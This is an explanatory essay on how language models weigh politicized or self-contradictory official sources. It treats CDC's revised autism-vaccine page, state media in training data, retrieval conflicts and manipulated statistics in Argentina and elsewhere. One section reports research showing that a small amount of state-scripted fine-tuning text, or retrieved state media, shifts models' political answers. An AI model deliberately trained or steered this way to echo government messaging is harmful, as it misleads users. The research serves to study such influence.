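# How language models should weigh official sources when institutions are politicized or contradict themselves

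## Official sources and how language models use them

Suppose a parent asks a chatbot, "Do vaccines cause autism?" The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, has published two different answers. CDC's *About Vaccines for your Children*, a page for parents that was still online in June 2026, answers nearly the same question with "No" and adds that studies and reviews "continue to show no relationship". CDC's *Autism and Vaccines*, a page for the general public, calls the statement that vaccines do not cause autism "not an evidence-based claim", on the grounds that studies have not ruled out the possibility. The two answers do not strictly contradict each other, since researchers can find no sign of a link without excluding every conceivable one, but they could lead a parent to different decisions about whether to vaccinate.

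A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that has learned to produce text from an enormous body of writing and can often search the web before replying. Government websites are an obvious source for questions about health, benefits, elections or the economy, and they usually serve the person asking because agencies employ specialists and collect data that few others could afford to collect. These websites are harder to rely on when an agency contradicts itself, or when political leaders have put a claim on its website that its own evidence contradicts.

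### How many people ask

KFF (2026), a US health policy research organisation, surveyed 2,480 American adults in May 2026 and found that 29% use AI tools or chatbots for health information or advice at least once a month, up from 17% in June 2024. In an earlier poll, which KFF reported in March 2026, 32% had turned to AI for health information in the past year, compared with 80% who had asked a doctor and 68% who had used a search engine. KFF points out that search results may also include AI-written summaries, so counting only people who knowingly consult AI probably misses some who read its output.

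In the March poll, 69% of people who had asked AI about health trusted it a great deal or a fair amount to give reliable information, while about eight in ten non-users trusted it little or not at all. KFF has figures on checking only for social media users, 21% of whom usually go to a health agency's website to verify what they have read. A parent who did the same after asking a chatbot about autism could land on either CDC page.

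The parent's question is common. According to KFF's *A CDC Website Change May Contribute to the Public's Uncertainty*, 61% of parents had heard by April 2025 the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine had been proven to cause autism. Fewer than 5% of adults thought the claim was definitely true, and most called it "probably true" or "probably false", so an answer could sway many of them. KFF has also found that people who consult social media or AI weekly about health are more likely than others to endorse false claims about vaccines. This correlation may only mean that people with doubts ask more often.

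These figures all concern health, so they don't measure how many people ask chatbots how to register to vote or what the unemployment rate is.

### From a page to an answer

An official page can affect the answer the parent gets at four points: when the model is trained, when the search engine ranks pages, when the system passes text to the model, and when the model writes the answer.

Developers train a language model to predict the next word across trillions of words of text, taken largely from copies of public web pages. The model becomes likely to produce statements that recur in that text in many wordings. It usually keeps no reliable record of which page a statement came from, so readers cannot trace this influence as they could by following a link.

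The best measurements of government influence at this stage concern state media, meaning news outlets that a government owns, runs or heavily influences. State media differ from agency web pages but enter a model by the same route. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, searched FineWeb, a public collection of web text for training models, for pages from known state outlets and extracted 118 million articles in 114 languages. These outlets' share of English pages fell from 0.36% in 2013 to 0.19% in 2025. Their share can be much larger in languages with little text online, such as Uyghur (17.8%) and Belarusian (7.8%). A large share does not necessarily mean propaganda, since the 7.7% share in Norwegian Nynorsk comes entirely from editorially independent public broadcasting.

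Among English state media pages, the share from outlets under government editorial control rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Li and colleagues attribute the last steep rise mainly to publishers blocking web crawlers. The number of pages from independent outlets fell several-fold, while the number from controlled outlets changed far less. Training data can therefore shift toward government-controlled outlets even if governments add no pages.

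In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues found that 1.64% of the Chinese-language documents in another public training collection matched media that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the match rate reached as high as 24%. They then gave an open model, Llama 2, further training on such material. After as few as 6,400 documents, its answers to political questions in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time. A small share of the training text can therefore have a large effect on answers about the subjects where it is concentrated. The study's audits of commercial models date from 2023 and 2024. Messing, a co-author, has since repeated the memorisation test and found that newer models complete phrases from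 state media at substantially higher rates. This shows that the material is still present in the models, but not that their answers agree with it.

Some developers leave sources out at this stage. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a multilingual model, describes filtering Russian-language web text to reduce state propaganda. It cites a network of more than 190 websites that a French government agency exposed in 2024 for spreading pro-Russian material across Europe.

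After training, a language model can answer questions using retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system fetches documents for each question and the model writes its answer from them. The system turns the parent's question into a query, scores candidate pages or passages, and keeps the few with the highest scores. A page that falls just below the cutoff has no effect on the answer, however good it is. The score may reflect how closely a passage matches the question, how recent it is, or the standing of the website. A score for the whole website cannot distinguish the two CDC pages, because both are on cdc.gov. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which multilingual systems favoured documents in the language of the question or in languages with plentiful text. Two parents who ask the same question in different languages may therefore get answers based on different governments'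 pages.

The selected passages go into the prompt, the text a model receives before it writes. Systems often cut long pages into pieces first, and where they cut can change the meaning. *Autism and Vaccines* still carries the heading "Vaccines do not cause Autism", with an asterisk, above paragraphs that dispute it. A system that retrieved the heading without those paragraphs would give the model the opposite of the page's message. Retrieved text can also change a model's answer. When Li and colleagues had models answer questions about territorial disputes with a country's state media in the prompt, the answers shifted toward that country's claims, most strongly when the articles were in English and aimed at foreign readers.

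A knowledge conflict is a disagreement between retrieved documents, or between a document and what the model learned in training. The design of RAG does not determine which version the model will follow. The parent's question can produce both kinds of conflict. A search may return the two CDC pages together. When the agency changed its autism page in November 2025, Disability Scoop's *CDC Revises Autism-Vaccine Stance, Alarming Experts* (2025) noted that other CDC and Food and Drug Administration pages still reported no link. A model trained on text from before the change will have learned the earlier wording, which appeared under the same title and agency name.

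The last point is when the model writes its answer. It may state a claim as fact, attribute it to an agency, set it against other evidence or leave it out, and the system may attach links. The model could tell the parent "Vaccines may cause autism", or it could say "A CDC page now disputes the statement that vaccines do not cause autism, although large studies of the MMR vaccine have found no link." Either sentence could carry a link to *Autism and Vaccines* that accurately shows where the words came from, but the link would not make the first sentence true.

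### What counts as a politically imposed claim

An official source is a publication that a government body issues in its own name, such as a web page, statistic, report or recommendation. Its technical content is the data, studies and expert assessments that the agency produces or relies on. A politically imposed claim is a statement that political leaders put in an official source even though the agency's technical staff have not assessed it or disagree with it.

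A single page can contain all of these. In the technical content of *Autism and Vaccines*, CDC acknowledges that earlier expert reviews found no association between the MMR vaccine and autism, with "a high strength of evidence". The claim at the top of the page has a different origin, if press accounts are right. Axios, citing a Washington Post report, wrote in *CDC changes website to promote debunked vaccines-autism link* (2025) that nobody had consulted the agency's career scientists about the change. A spokesman for the health department, which oversees CDC, defended the new text as "gold standard, evidence-based science".

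The definition concerns how a statement came to be published, so a statement can meet it and still be true, as when a minister overrules the staff and turns out to be right. But the reader loses the usual reason for trusting the statement, which is that people who know the evidence endorse it. Americans seem to make a similar distinction. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey reported by KFF, 67% were confident that career scientists at federal health agencies provide trustworthy information, and 43% said the same of the agencies' leaders.

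Agencies also change or misstate things for ordinary reasons, so a system that treated every change as interference would often be wrong. New evidence is one ordinary reason for a change. In 2008, CDC's *Research on Vaccines & Autism* stated that "the weight of the evidence" was against an association and that the agency's own studies were continuing. By 2020, an earlier version of CDC's *Autism and Vaccines* stated, "There is no link between vaccines and autism." Researchers had published further work in between, including a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies. The wording became firmer as the evidence grew, and a model should prefer the 2020 statement to the 2008 one.

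An official figure can also be wrong because of an honest mistake, as when an analyst misplaces a decimal point and an agency publishes an infection rate ten times too high. The staff did not intend the figure, and no leader asked for it. The remedy is to find the corrected figure and use it.

A policy choice based on values can look like a factual claim. Between 1999 and 2001, manufacturers removed thimerosal, a preservative containing mercury, from nearly all childhood vaccines or cut it to trace amounts, according to an archived copy of CDC's *Autism and Vaccines*. They did so as a precaution, before researchers had completed the studies that found it harmless. Those studies are evidence about whether thimerosal harms children, but they don't show that the precaution was a mistake, because a study can't determine how much caution to exercise under uncertainty. A model can report the decision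 on the agency's authority, since the agency knows what it decided, but it needs the studies to answer whether thimerosal is harmful.

Leaders who impose a claim often describe it as a revision after new evidence, and a reader who has only the page may be unable to tell the difference. The dates of the cited evidence help a little. The four reviews of infant vaccines that CDC summarises in the current *Autism and Vaccines* appeared between 1991 and 2021, so all of them were available while the page still had its older wording.

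### Reliability, credibility and two errors

Source reliability is how often a source's statements of a given kind turn out to be true. Claim credibility is how probable a particular statement is, given all the evidence. If an agency is right in 98 of every 100 statements about vaccine safety, its record is a good reason to believe the next one, absent other information. That record is a much weaker reason when strong studies suggest that the next statement is one of the two that are wrong.

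An agency's reliability can depend on the kind of claim, since it may count measles cases accurately and still publish a poor account of what causes autism. Reliability can also change over time. Li and colleagues took their ratings of state outlets from State Media Monitor, a database that moved the US Agency for Global Media, the parent body of Voice of America, from independent to controlled in 2025. They applied the 2025 ratings to every year, so articles that Voice of America published a decade earlier now count as controlled. They acknowledge this limitation and report that the overall trend looks similar under the 2022 ratings, with a rise from 33% to 82%, but the 2025 label is still a poor guide to a single old article.

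A system that treats reliability and credibility as the same thing can make two errors. Blind deference is accepting a claim because of its source's authority, regardless of the evidence against it. A chatbot would make this error if it told the parent that the link is an open question because CDC now treats it as one, ignoring the agency's other pages and decades of research. Partisan discounting is giving a source less weight because of its political side rather than its record or evidence. An example would be a chatbot that ignored everything CDC published under one party's administration. The parent would then miss the advice in *About Vaccines for your Children* on side effects and timing, which nobody has shown to be wrong, and any outbreak figures the agency had issued since the election.

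Lowering a source's weight is not partisan in itself. The TildeOpen developers could point to documented manipulation, and a system that trusted CDC less on autism after comparing the new page with the studies would have similar grounds. A useful check is to imagine the same page, with the same evidence and edit history, under a government of the other party. If the page's weight would change, the judgment is partisan.

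## How political claims enter official publications

Readers can't judge a page by its evidence and edit history unless they know who changed it and why. For most official pages, nobody outside the agency knows this. CDC's *Autism and Vaccines* is an exception because officials described the change to reporters, the health secretary said he had ordered it, and saved copies show the wording before and after.

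### Who changed CDC's autism page

Until 19 November 2025, CDC stated on the page that studies had shown "no link between receiving vaccines and developing autism spectrum disorder", according to Public Citizen, an advocacy group that recorded both versions. CDC also reported no link between autism and any vaccine ingredient. In the new text, CDC disputes that conclusion and says health authorities have ignored studies supporting a link. It justifies the change by citing the Data Quality Act, which requires federal agencies to ensure the quality and objectivity of the information they publish. CDC now says the old sentence violated the act because no study had shown that infant vaccines do not cause autism.

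*CDC website is changed to include false claim about autism and vaccines*, from CBS News, cites CDC officials who said that political appointees at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) devised the change and told an employee in the acting CDC director's office to make it. Earlier changes to the page had gone through experts at two CDC centres, one for birth defects and developmental disabilities and one for immunization and respiratory diseases. This time, the officials said, the relevant staff had no input. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary and a longtime critic of vaccines, later told the New York Times that he had personally ordered the change, which settles who was responsible. The account of who was left out comes from unnamed officials, although several news organisations reported the same thing.

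HHS defended the page's content rather than the procedure. Its communications director, Andrew Nixon, told CBS News that studies "have not definitively ruled out potential associations" and that public health agencies had ignored or dismissed research on possible biological mechanisms. He called the edit a "common-sense update".

The page's central argument had been circulating outside the agency for years. The Informed Consent Action Network, a group that campaigns against vaccines, complained in a lawsuit against the government that HHS had failed to name any studies showing that vaccines given to babies do not cause autism (ICAN, 2021). Gounder recounts in *What the CDC's Vaccine Language Shift Reveals About Pseudoscience* that Peter McCullough credited the edit to another outside group, his own foundation, saying that CDC had responded directly to a report it published on 27 October 2025.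 HHS did not comment, and McCullough's word is not proof.

CDC kept the heading "Vaccines do not cause Autism" because of a political agreement. Bill Cassidy, a Republican senator and physician, chairs the Senate health committee, and Kennedy needed his vote to become secretary. KFF Health News reports that Cassidy voted for him after securing an agreement that included a promise not to remove CDC statements that vaccines do not cause autism. CDC explained in a footnote that the heading "has not been removed due to an agreement with the chair" of the committee. So political leaders decided what happened to both the heading and the text that disputes it, and only the heading agrees with what the agency's scientists had concluded.

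The Washington Times (2025) noted the next day that the edit did not extend to CDC's page for parents. An autism researcher told The Transmitter that most of CDC's other information on autism was accurate and helpful. By March 2026, however, members of the U.S. Senate (2026) had written a letter objecting to changes in the autism information on the websites of both CDC and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

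### The evidence on vaccines and autism

The idea that the MMR vaccine causes autism goes back to a fraudulent 1998 paper by the British researcher Andrew Wakefield, which the journal later retracted. Researchers in seven countries have since found no link in more than 40 high-quality studies covering over 5.6 million people, according to an American Academy of Pediatrics count cited in FactCheck.org's *Revised CDC Website About Autism and Vaccines Is Not Evidence-Based*.

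In one of the largest of these studies, Anders Hviid, a Danish epidemiologist, and colleagues followed 657,461 children and reported in 2019 that the autism rate among those who had received the MMR vaccine was 0.93 times the rate among those who had not. The 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 0.85 to 1.02, or from 15% lower among vaccinated children to 2% higher. That makes a large increase very unlikely. Following more children would narrow the range, but no study can shrink it to exactly zero effect. CDC's sentence that studies "have not ruled out the possibility" would therefore remain true after any number of reassuring studies, so a parent can learn almost nothing about the risk from it.

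The CDC page's best argument concerns the other infant vaccines. In 2012 the Institute of Medicine, which advised the government on health, found the evidence "inadequate to accept or reject" a causal relationship between autism and the vaccines against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Federal reviews in 2014 and 2021 reached the same conclusion. CDC reports these findings correctly. They mean that researchers had done few good studies of those vaccines on their own, not that anyone had found harm.

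Researchers had instead tested what the infant vaccines have in common. According to the December 2020 version of CDC's page, nine studies that the agency had funded or conducted since 2003 found no link between autism and vaccines containing thimerosal. Another study counted the antigens, the substances that provoke an immune response, in the vaccines children received during their first two years, and found the same total for children with and without autism. Attention later moved to aluminium, which manufacturers add to several infant vaccines to strengthen the immune response. In July 2025, Hviid and colleagues published a study of more than 1.2 million Danish children that found no association between aluminium from vaccines and autism. The evidence is less direct for the other vaccines than for MMR, but every specific explanation that researchers have tested has failed.

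The CDC cites the Danish aluminium study as a reason for doubt. Its page gives a 67% higher risk of Asperger's syndrome per milligram of aluminium among children born between 2007 and 2018, a result from the study's supplementary material. FactCheck.org points out that this result rests on few cases and that the main analysis found no such increase. The journal's editor noted that the secondary analyses included over 540 comparisons. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5% of the time. By that standard, about 27 of 540 comparisons would be significant even if aluminium had no effect.

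The other objections on the page are weaker. CDC notes that the MMR studies are observational, so researchers compared children whose families had already decided whether to vaccinate. A randomised trial would avoid some bias but would have to withhold a vaccine that protects children from measles. CDC also suggests that Danish results may not apply in the United States because the vaccination schedules differ. Larson (2025), a researcher in immunology and vaccines who filed a formal complaint about the page, answers that Danish children get their first MMR dose at 15 months and American children at 12 to 15 months.

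An older CDC page describes a study supporting a link between vaccination and autism, although health authorities have been accused of ignoring such studies. In that study, children with autism were slightly more likely than other children to have been vaccinated between their second and third birthdays. The researchers thought the most likely reason was that preschool special education programmes require vaccination. CDC published that explanation and invited others to analyse the data.

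### The page in late 2026

The page became a bargaining chip again in July 2026, when the Senate was considering Erica Schwartz, President Trump's nominee for CDC director. ABC11's *Dr. Erica Schwartz faces questions about vaccines at CDC director confirmation hearing* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders asked her whether she would remove the page. The following week, CDC replaced the footnote about the Senate agreement with "Scientists have not identified the root causes of autism" and a promise to add reliable new evidence. Disability Scoop's *CDC Faces Renewed Criticism Over Stance On Autism, Vaccines* (2026) reports that Cassidy called the edit a "sign of good faith" and agreed to support Schwartz, but insisted that the rest of the page was still wrong.

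The edit made it harder for readers to work out where the text came from. The old footnote was the only place on the page where CDC disclosed why the heading contradicted the paragraphs below it. A copy from 5 September 2026 no longer includes that disclosure, and its body text is the same as in a copy from April.

That body text still relies on a retracted study. CDC describes a threefold risk of autism among newborns who received a hepatitis B vaccine in their first month, and adds that a 2014 federal review judged the study reliable enough to include but found the evidence insufficient. The study's publisher retracted it in May 2026 after an independent statistical reviewer found "fundamental methodological flaws", according to NOTUS's *The CDC’s Website Still Cites a Retracted Study Linking Vaccines and Autism*. Larson had told CDC six months earlier that the study's sample contained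 only 33 children with autism, nine of them vaccinated.

On 23 November 2025, Larson filed a complaint under the Data Quality Act, which lets anyone ask an agency to correct its information. She raised 24 objections and demanded that CDC take the page down. Several of the objections are strong. For example, she traces the page's statement that about half of surveyed parents of autistic children blame vaccines to a survey that 77 parents answered. Others fail, such as her incorrect claim that "mitochondrial disorders" is not a medical term. On the same day, Ivey (2025) asked for only one sentence to be removed, the one about authorities ignoring studies.

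CDC aims to answer such requests within 60 days. On 15 May 2026, it told Ivey in an interim reply that his request was still under review and that it expected to respond by 15 July. The sentence and everything Larson had disputed were still on the page in September.

The delay alone is weak evidence of obstruction. CDC took until April 2026 to answer unrelated requests from October and November 2024, and blamed the reorganisation that began in January 2025. NIH (2026), the government's medical research agency, needed more than five months for a request it received in January 2026. But the procedure has a gap. According to CDC's *Information Quality Support*, the head of the centre where the information originated normally handles the request. If political appointees at HHS wrote the autism text, it did not originate in any CDC centre, and the experts who would usually answer for the page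 had no part in it.

### Other routes into official publications

Leaders can get a claim published in an agency's name by bypassing its staff, as happened at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) in September 2019. After President Trump named Alabama among the states that Hurricane Dorian would probably hit harder than expected, the Birmingham, Alabama, office of NOAA's National Weather Service announced that the state would see no impacts. Five days later, NOAA issued an unsigned statement criticising the office for having spoken "in absolute terms".

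Earlier forecasts had given a small part of Alabama a slight chance of tropical-storm-force winds. As in the CDC case, officials used a remote possibility to discredit a statement that was right for practical purposes. The National Academy of Public Administration, which investigated for NOAA, concluded in 2020 that NOAA's acting head and a senior communications official had violated the agency's scientific integrity policy. They had not given the Birmingham forecasters a chance to contribute to a statement about their own work.

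A leader can also overrule reviewers publicly. In December 2011 the FDA was ready to let people of any age buy Plan B One-Step, an emergency contraceptive, without a prescription. Kathleen Sebelius, President Obama's health secretary, ordered the agency to refuse, saying the manufacturer had not provided enough data on the youngest girls who might use it. Margaret Hamburg, the FDA commissioner, published a statement the same day agreeing with her staff that the evidence was adequate. In 2013 a federal judge found the secretary's decision politically motivated and scientifically unjustified. But anyone who looked up the decision in 2011 could already read both assessments and see who had made each, whereas readers of the CDC page have no such record.

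Commissioning a report is slower but yields a document that looks like ordinary science. In 2025 Chris Wright, the US energy secretary, chose five researchers known for challenging mainstream assessments of climate risk. In July his department published their report, *A Critical Review of Impacts of Greenhouse Gas Emissions on the U.S. Climate*, without the outside peer review that national climate assessments receive. The Environmental Protection Agency drew on the report when proposing to withdraw its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare, the legal basis for many climate rules. A review by the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, *Effects of Human-Caused Greenhouse Gas Emissions on U.S. Climate, Health, and Welfare*, concluded in September 2025 that the 2009 finding had been accurate and that the evidence for it had since grown stronger.

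Selecting authors for their views does not make each of their statements wrong, and the energy department's report is long enough to contain many correct ones. But a minister picked its five authors for their shared doubts, so their agreement does not show that the field agrees. A model that treated the report as the department's usual technical work would give it too much weight.

Leaders sometimes announce a conclusion before the official review is finished. On 18 August 2021 President Biden's senior health officials announced a plan to offer COVID-19 booster shots to all adults from the week of 20 September, conditional on an FDA evaluation that had not yet taken place. Two senior FDA vaccine scientists, Marion Gruber and Philip Krause, co-wrote an article in *The Lancet* arguing that the evidence did not yet show that the general population needed boosters. On 17 September the FDA's outside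 advisers voted 16 to 2 against boosters for everyone aged 16 and over, then unanimously supported them for older people and those at high risk. The early announcement put pressure on the reviewers, though the FDA did authorise boosters for all adults in November.

President Trump's order of 10 August 2026 on childhood vaccines is another example. Seitz and Armour (2026), in *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls as Trump Orders Baseless Changes*, report that Trump publicly blamed vaccines for the rise in autism while demanding fewer recommended shots. Kennedy had promised that his department would identify the causes of autism by September 2025, but it had still produced no evidence of a link with vaccines. The order does not directly mention autism, and the White House did not answer questions about what research had informed the president's views. Officials in 2021 had told the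 public which review was still to come, whereas the 2026 research is taking place in private, so outsiders cannot tell what result would count against the conclusion.

Officials can also influence what people learn by removing material. HealthDay reports that in November 2025 CDC removed a page explaining why it recommended COVID-19 vaccination during pregnancy and put a notice in its place. In June 2020 Brazil's health ministry, under President Jair Bolsonaro, stopped showing the cumulative numbers of COVID-19 cases and deaths on its website until a Supreme Court justice ordered it to restore them. Deletion is hard for a system that searches the web to detect, because it leaves no false sentence to find. The system finds other pages, or the model relies on what it learned in training. Relabelling a dataset is harder still to notice, since the file stays online under the same name.

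### Traces a reader or program could look for

Some of these routes leave traces that a careful reader could spot and a program could check for across many pages. All of these traces can also have innocent causes, so finding one is a reason to look further but doesn't prove political influence.

When an official publication changes its conclusion, the evidence should have changed too. A program could check this by comparing dates, but the result would be mixed for CDC's autism page. The reviews it cites are years older than the edit, while the Danish aluminium study appeared only four months before it. That study's main finding contradicts what CDC uses it to support, but detecting this requires reading the study.

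An agency may also have a good reason to revise a conclusion without new evidence. Its earlier wording may have been too strong, or better methods may have exposed flaws in studies it once trusted. HHS says it was correcting an overstatement. If CDC had changed "there is no link" to "large studies have found no link", the old evidence would have justified the change.

Neither CDC's autism page nor NOAA's Dorian statement names an author, so it is hard to check whether the people responsible knew the subject. But agencies publish most web pages this way, because teams write them and staff come and go. Named authors aren't necessarily independent either. The energy department's climate report listed all five authors, and critics used the names to show how narrow the selection had been. A missing name is more significant when the agency normally signs that type of document.

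A program can use archived copies to detect an altered sentence and check whether the agency gave a reason. If it checked only for a reason, it would flag the footnote edit of July 2026. The page doesn't explain that edit, and the public learned the reason from a senator. But the program would miss the far more important edit of November 2025, because CDC wrote several paragraphs about the Data Quality Act to justify it.

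Routine maintenance produces a huge number of unexplained changes. CDC said in its April 2026 letter that it was reviewing and redesigning all of its public web pages in late 2024. A program could reduce false alarms by ignoring layout and checking only for changes in what an agency claims, such as a "no" that becomes a "maybe".

**Conflict with sibling pages.** Leaders who rewrite one page often leave related pages unchanged, as happened at CDC in November 2025. A rewritten page may also conflict with publications from other official bodies. That month, the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO, 2025) published a fact sheet stating that there is no link between vaccines and autism.

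Official pages usually contradict each other because an agency that learns something new updates one page first, so for a while the correct page disagrees with the others. A system that always followed the majority of pages would then repeat the outdated answer. Poor coordination can also cause contradictions, even among political leaders. CBS News reported that HHS contradicted the director of NIH, one of its own agencies, about his plans to collect health data for autism research. A contradiction caused by a political claim can also disappear without the claim being corrected, because leaders who have time can change the remaining pages to match.

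**Staff objections** are the most informative of the traces, because the definition of a politically imposed claim depends on what the technical staff think. In the CDC, Plan B and booster cases, people inside the agency objected. Former officials may speak more freely than current ones. Daniel Jernigan, who resigned from CDC in August 2025, told reporters that Kennedy was moving toward "decision-based evidence making", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025).

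Experts also object for reasons other than interference. They may disagree in good faith about unsettled evidence, as the FDA scientists and the officials who favoured boosters did in 2021. They may also accept the facts behind a policy but dislike the policy, and someone who has resigned may have a grievance. The weight of an objection therefore depends on whether the objectors work on the subject, whether they dispute a fact or a decision, and whether colleagues with no stake in the dispute agree with them.

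Staff who fear for their jobs may say nothing, so their silence is poor evidence that they agree. Any objections they do make usually appear in newspapers, court files and inspectors' reports, and seldom on the disputed page. A system that retrieved only CDC's *Autism and Vaccines* page would find no sign that the agency's experts had been left out.

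## Measuring how far official figures are distorted

A program can compare a rewritten web page with a saved copy of the old one, but this method doesn't work for a false statistic if the agency never published the true figure. Researchers can still test the statistic if they find another measurement of the same thing that officials with a stake in the result cannot influence.

An official figure and an alternative measure of the same quantity will differ somewhat even when everyone is honest. Researchers can estimate how large a gap is normal by making the same comparison in other countries, or in earlier years, where they have little reason to suspect manipulation. If the alternative measure tracks official figures there but not in the suspect case, and differences in method don't explain why, the gap beyond the normal one is an estimate of the distortion.

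### Argentina's consumer prices

Annual inflation in Argentina passed 12% in 2006, and subsidies and price controls failed to contain it. In January 2007 the government took direct control of the national statistics institute, INDEC, and fired the people responsible for the consumer price index, the standard measure of inflation. Official inflation stayed below 9.7% that year, while surveys showed that people expected inflation as high as 30%.

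Expectations are weak evidence, since people can be wrong about prices. For *Online and Official Price Indexes*, Cavallo (2013) collected actual prices, using software that recorded each product's price on the website of Argentina's largest supermarket every day from October 2007 to March 2011. The government could not interfere because he collected the data remotely. This mattered because officials had tried to identify the shops that INDEC sampled, according to slides by Cavallo (2021). He dates the deception from 2007 to 2015.

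Cavallo built his index much as a statistics office would. He averaged the price changes within each category, such as milk or eggs, and chained the daily averages into a category index *I*. He then combined the categories using the official CPI weights *w*:

supermarket index = sum of (*w* × *I*) ÷ sum of *w*

He compared the result with the official index for the same kinds of goods, and did the same in four other countries. In Chile, average annual inflation was 3.00% online and 3.19% in official data. In Venezuela, the rates were 27.43% and 29.38%. The two rates were also close on average in Brazil and Colombia. In Argentina, inflation was 20.14% online and 8.38% in official data. Over the whole period, Argentina's online index more than doubled, while its official index rose 35%.

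One supermarket might not represent a country, so Cavallo tried a second, smaller one with richer customers. He also tried an index of only the products under government price controls, and a basket of 45 basic foods matched to INDEC's. Inflation was far above the official rate every time. The price of the food basket rose 91% by his count and 31% by INDEC's.

The official series was still useful for some questions. Like the online series, it shows inflation falling in early 2009, rising in early 2010 and falling slightly in early 2011. Cavallo could closely reproduce the official index by taking a third of the online inflation rate, which led him to suspect that officials were changing the final totals rather than thousands of individual prices. A model could therefore have relied on INDEC for whether inflation fell in 2009, but not for how high it was. The official series was sometimes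 unreliable even about when prices changed. In March 2008, a farmers' strike caused shortages and online food prices jumped, but the price of INDEC's food basket barely changed.

Many people who needed the figures stopped relying on them, and economists, private institutions and provincial governments calculated their own. In February 2011 several economists received official letters that imposed large fines and threatened jail if they continued to publish, and most of those under threat eventually complied. Seven provinces announced that they would stop publishing too. A system that judged the official rate by counting the sources that disagreed with it would have found fewer as the pressure grew, although the evidence had not weakened. Cavallo's website, Inflación Verdadera ("True Inflation"), continued to publish an index for Argentina until February 2018.

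The government's behaviour was also consistent with the higher rate. It raised the minimum wage by about 25% in both 2011 and 2012. This would be weak evidence on its own, because a government may want wages to rise faster than prices, but it is what one would expect if officials knew that inflation was well above 8%.

### Economic growth and night lights

Gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what a country produces, is harder to check because nobody outside a government can collect all the data behind it. Economists use satellite images of night lights instead, since places usually get brighter as they grow richer and officials can't easily fake the images.

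Martinez (2017), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, used these images to compare democracies with autocracies. In a summary under the same title, the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago explains that the data cover 184 countries from 1992 to 2013. Martinez took GDP figures from the World Bank and ratings of political freedom from Freedom House, a research and advocacy organisation. He then estimated the elasticity of GDP with respect to light, meaning the percentage by which reported GDP rises when light rises by 1%. In simplified form, the model is:

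reported growth = (*a* + *b* × autocracy) × growth in light

If governments everywhere reported honestly, and light tracked real growth equally well under every kind of government, *b* would be zero. Martinez found that it was positive, so the same increase in light went with more reported growth in autocracies. He estimates that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35% of the true rate, so a government would report 2% growth as 2.7%. Over 20 years at those rates, the reported economy would grow by 70% and the real one by 49%.

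Autocracies might also differ from democracies in ways that affect light without anyone lying. Farming, for example, produces little light for its value, and a new steelworks may brighten an area more than a new software company. Martinez found that the gap remained after he accounted for economic structure, level of development and many other characteristics. The gap was also larger where governments had more reason to exaggerate or faced weaker constraints, which an innocent explanation would also have to account for.

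The images also have technical faults. Regan and co-authors (2025) report that the sensors cannot register brightness above a maximum, light spills into neighbouring areas, and different satellites give different readings. Their corrected series for 1992 to 2023 predicts local development in low-income settings better than the raw data does. Such faults make any single country's estimate less certain, but they would create a false gap between regimes only if they affected autocracies differently.

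Night-time light is too imprecise to replace official growth figures. *Measuring Economic Growth from Outer Space* (Henderson, Storeygard and Weil, 2012) combines the two for countries with poor national accounts, and its best estimate gives them roughly equal weight. The 35% exaggeration is also an average across many governments, some of which may report honestly while others exaggerate far more, so dividing a particular autocracy's growth rate by 1.35 would give a false impression of precision.

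Democracies are not a perfectly honest baseline either. Chan and co-authors compared democracies' reported growth with satellite images of their night lights and found that a 1% overstatement preceded a rise of about 0.5% in voters' support for the incumbent. They interpret this as a political reward for manipulation. But real growth that satellites miss, such as growth in services, would also look like overstatement and could also make a government popular.

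### Altered labels in US health datasets

The numbers in a dataset can stay the same while their stated meaning changes. Freilich and Kesselheim (2025), in *Data manipulation within the US Federal Government*, looked for such changes in datasets from the US health department, the CDC and the Department of Veterans Affairs. They selected 232 datasets that the agencies had modified between 20 January and 25 March 2025, excluding any that were routinely updated at least once a month or had no archived copy. They compared each dataset's wording with the copy in the Internet Archive, which saves copies of web pages.

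They found substantial alterations in 114 of the datasets, or 49%. In 106 of these, the agency had replaced the word "gender" with "sex". Of the alterations, 89 affected how the data were classified, such as a column heading, and the other 25 affected descriptions. Only 15 of the 114 datasets carried any notice of the change. The Department of Veterans Affairs, for example, renamed a column in a dataset on 2021 health care use. It had not changed the dataset since 2022, and the change log was still empty two months after the renaming.

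The 49% figure is a share of the datasets that agencies had modified in those nine weeks, so it doesn't mean that half of all federal health data changed. The Journalist's Resource's *Government health datasets were altered without documentation, Lancet study shows* (2025) adds that the sample may not be representative, because many datasets have no archived copy.

Freilich and Kesselheim tracked only changes in wording, and Euronews (2025) noted that it was unclear whether any numbers had changed. A new label can mislead researchers even if the numbers stayed the same. Some people answer a question about gender differently from one about sex, so if a survey asked about gender and the column now reads "sex", an analyst will misunderstand what the answers measure. In 28 of the altered datasets, however, the change made the labels more consistent, because the agency had already used "sex" elsewhere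 for the same data.

The agencies did not explain the changes, but a presidential order of 20 January had told them to use "sex" instead of "gender". The changes are a good reason to check an archived copy before using these columns, but a much weaker reason to distrust the count of strokes in the same file. Michelle Kaufman, a gender researcher at Johns Hopkins University, went further and told her students that they might want to find data unconnected to the US government. For many subjects no equivalent exists, and Freilich acknowledged that the government can gather information that others cannot.

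### The dismissal of the labor statistics commissioner

On 1 August 2025 the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which produces the main US figures on jobs and prices, reported that employers had added only 73,000 jobs in July, and it sharply lowered its figures for May and June. Lichtenberg (2025) reported that President Trump ordered the firing of the bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day. Trump called the numbers "rigged" and accused her of inflating job growth before the 2024 election to help his opponent, Kamala Harris.

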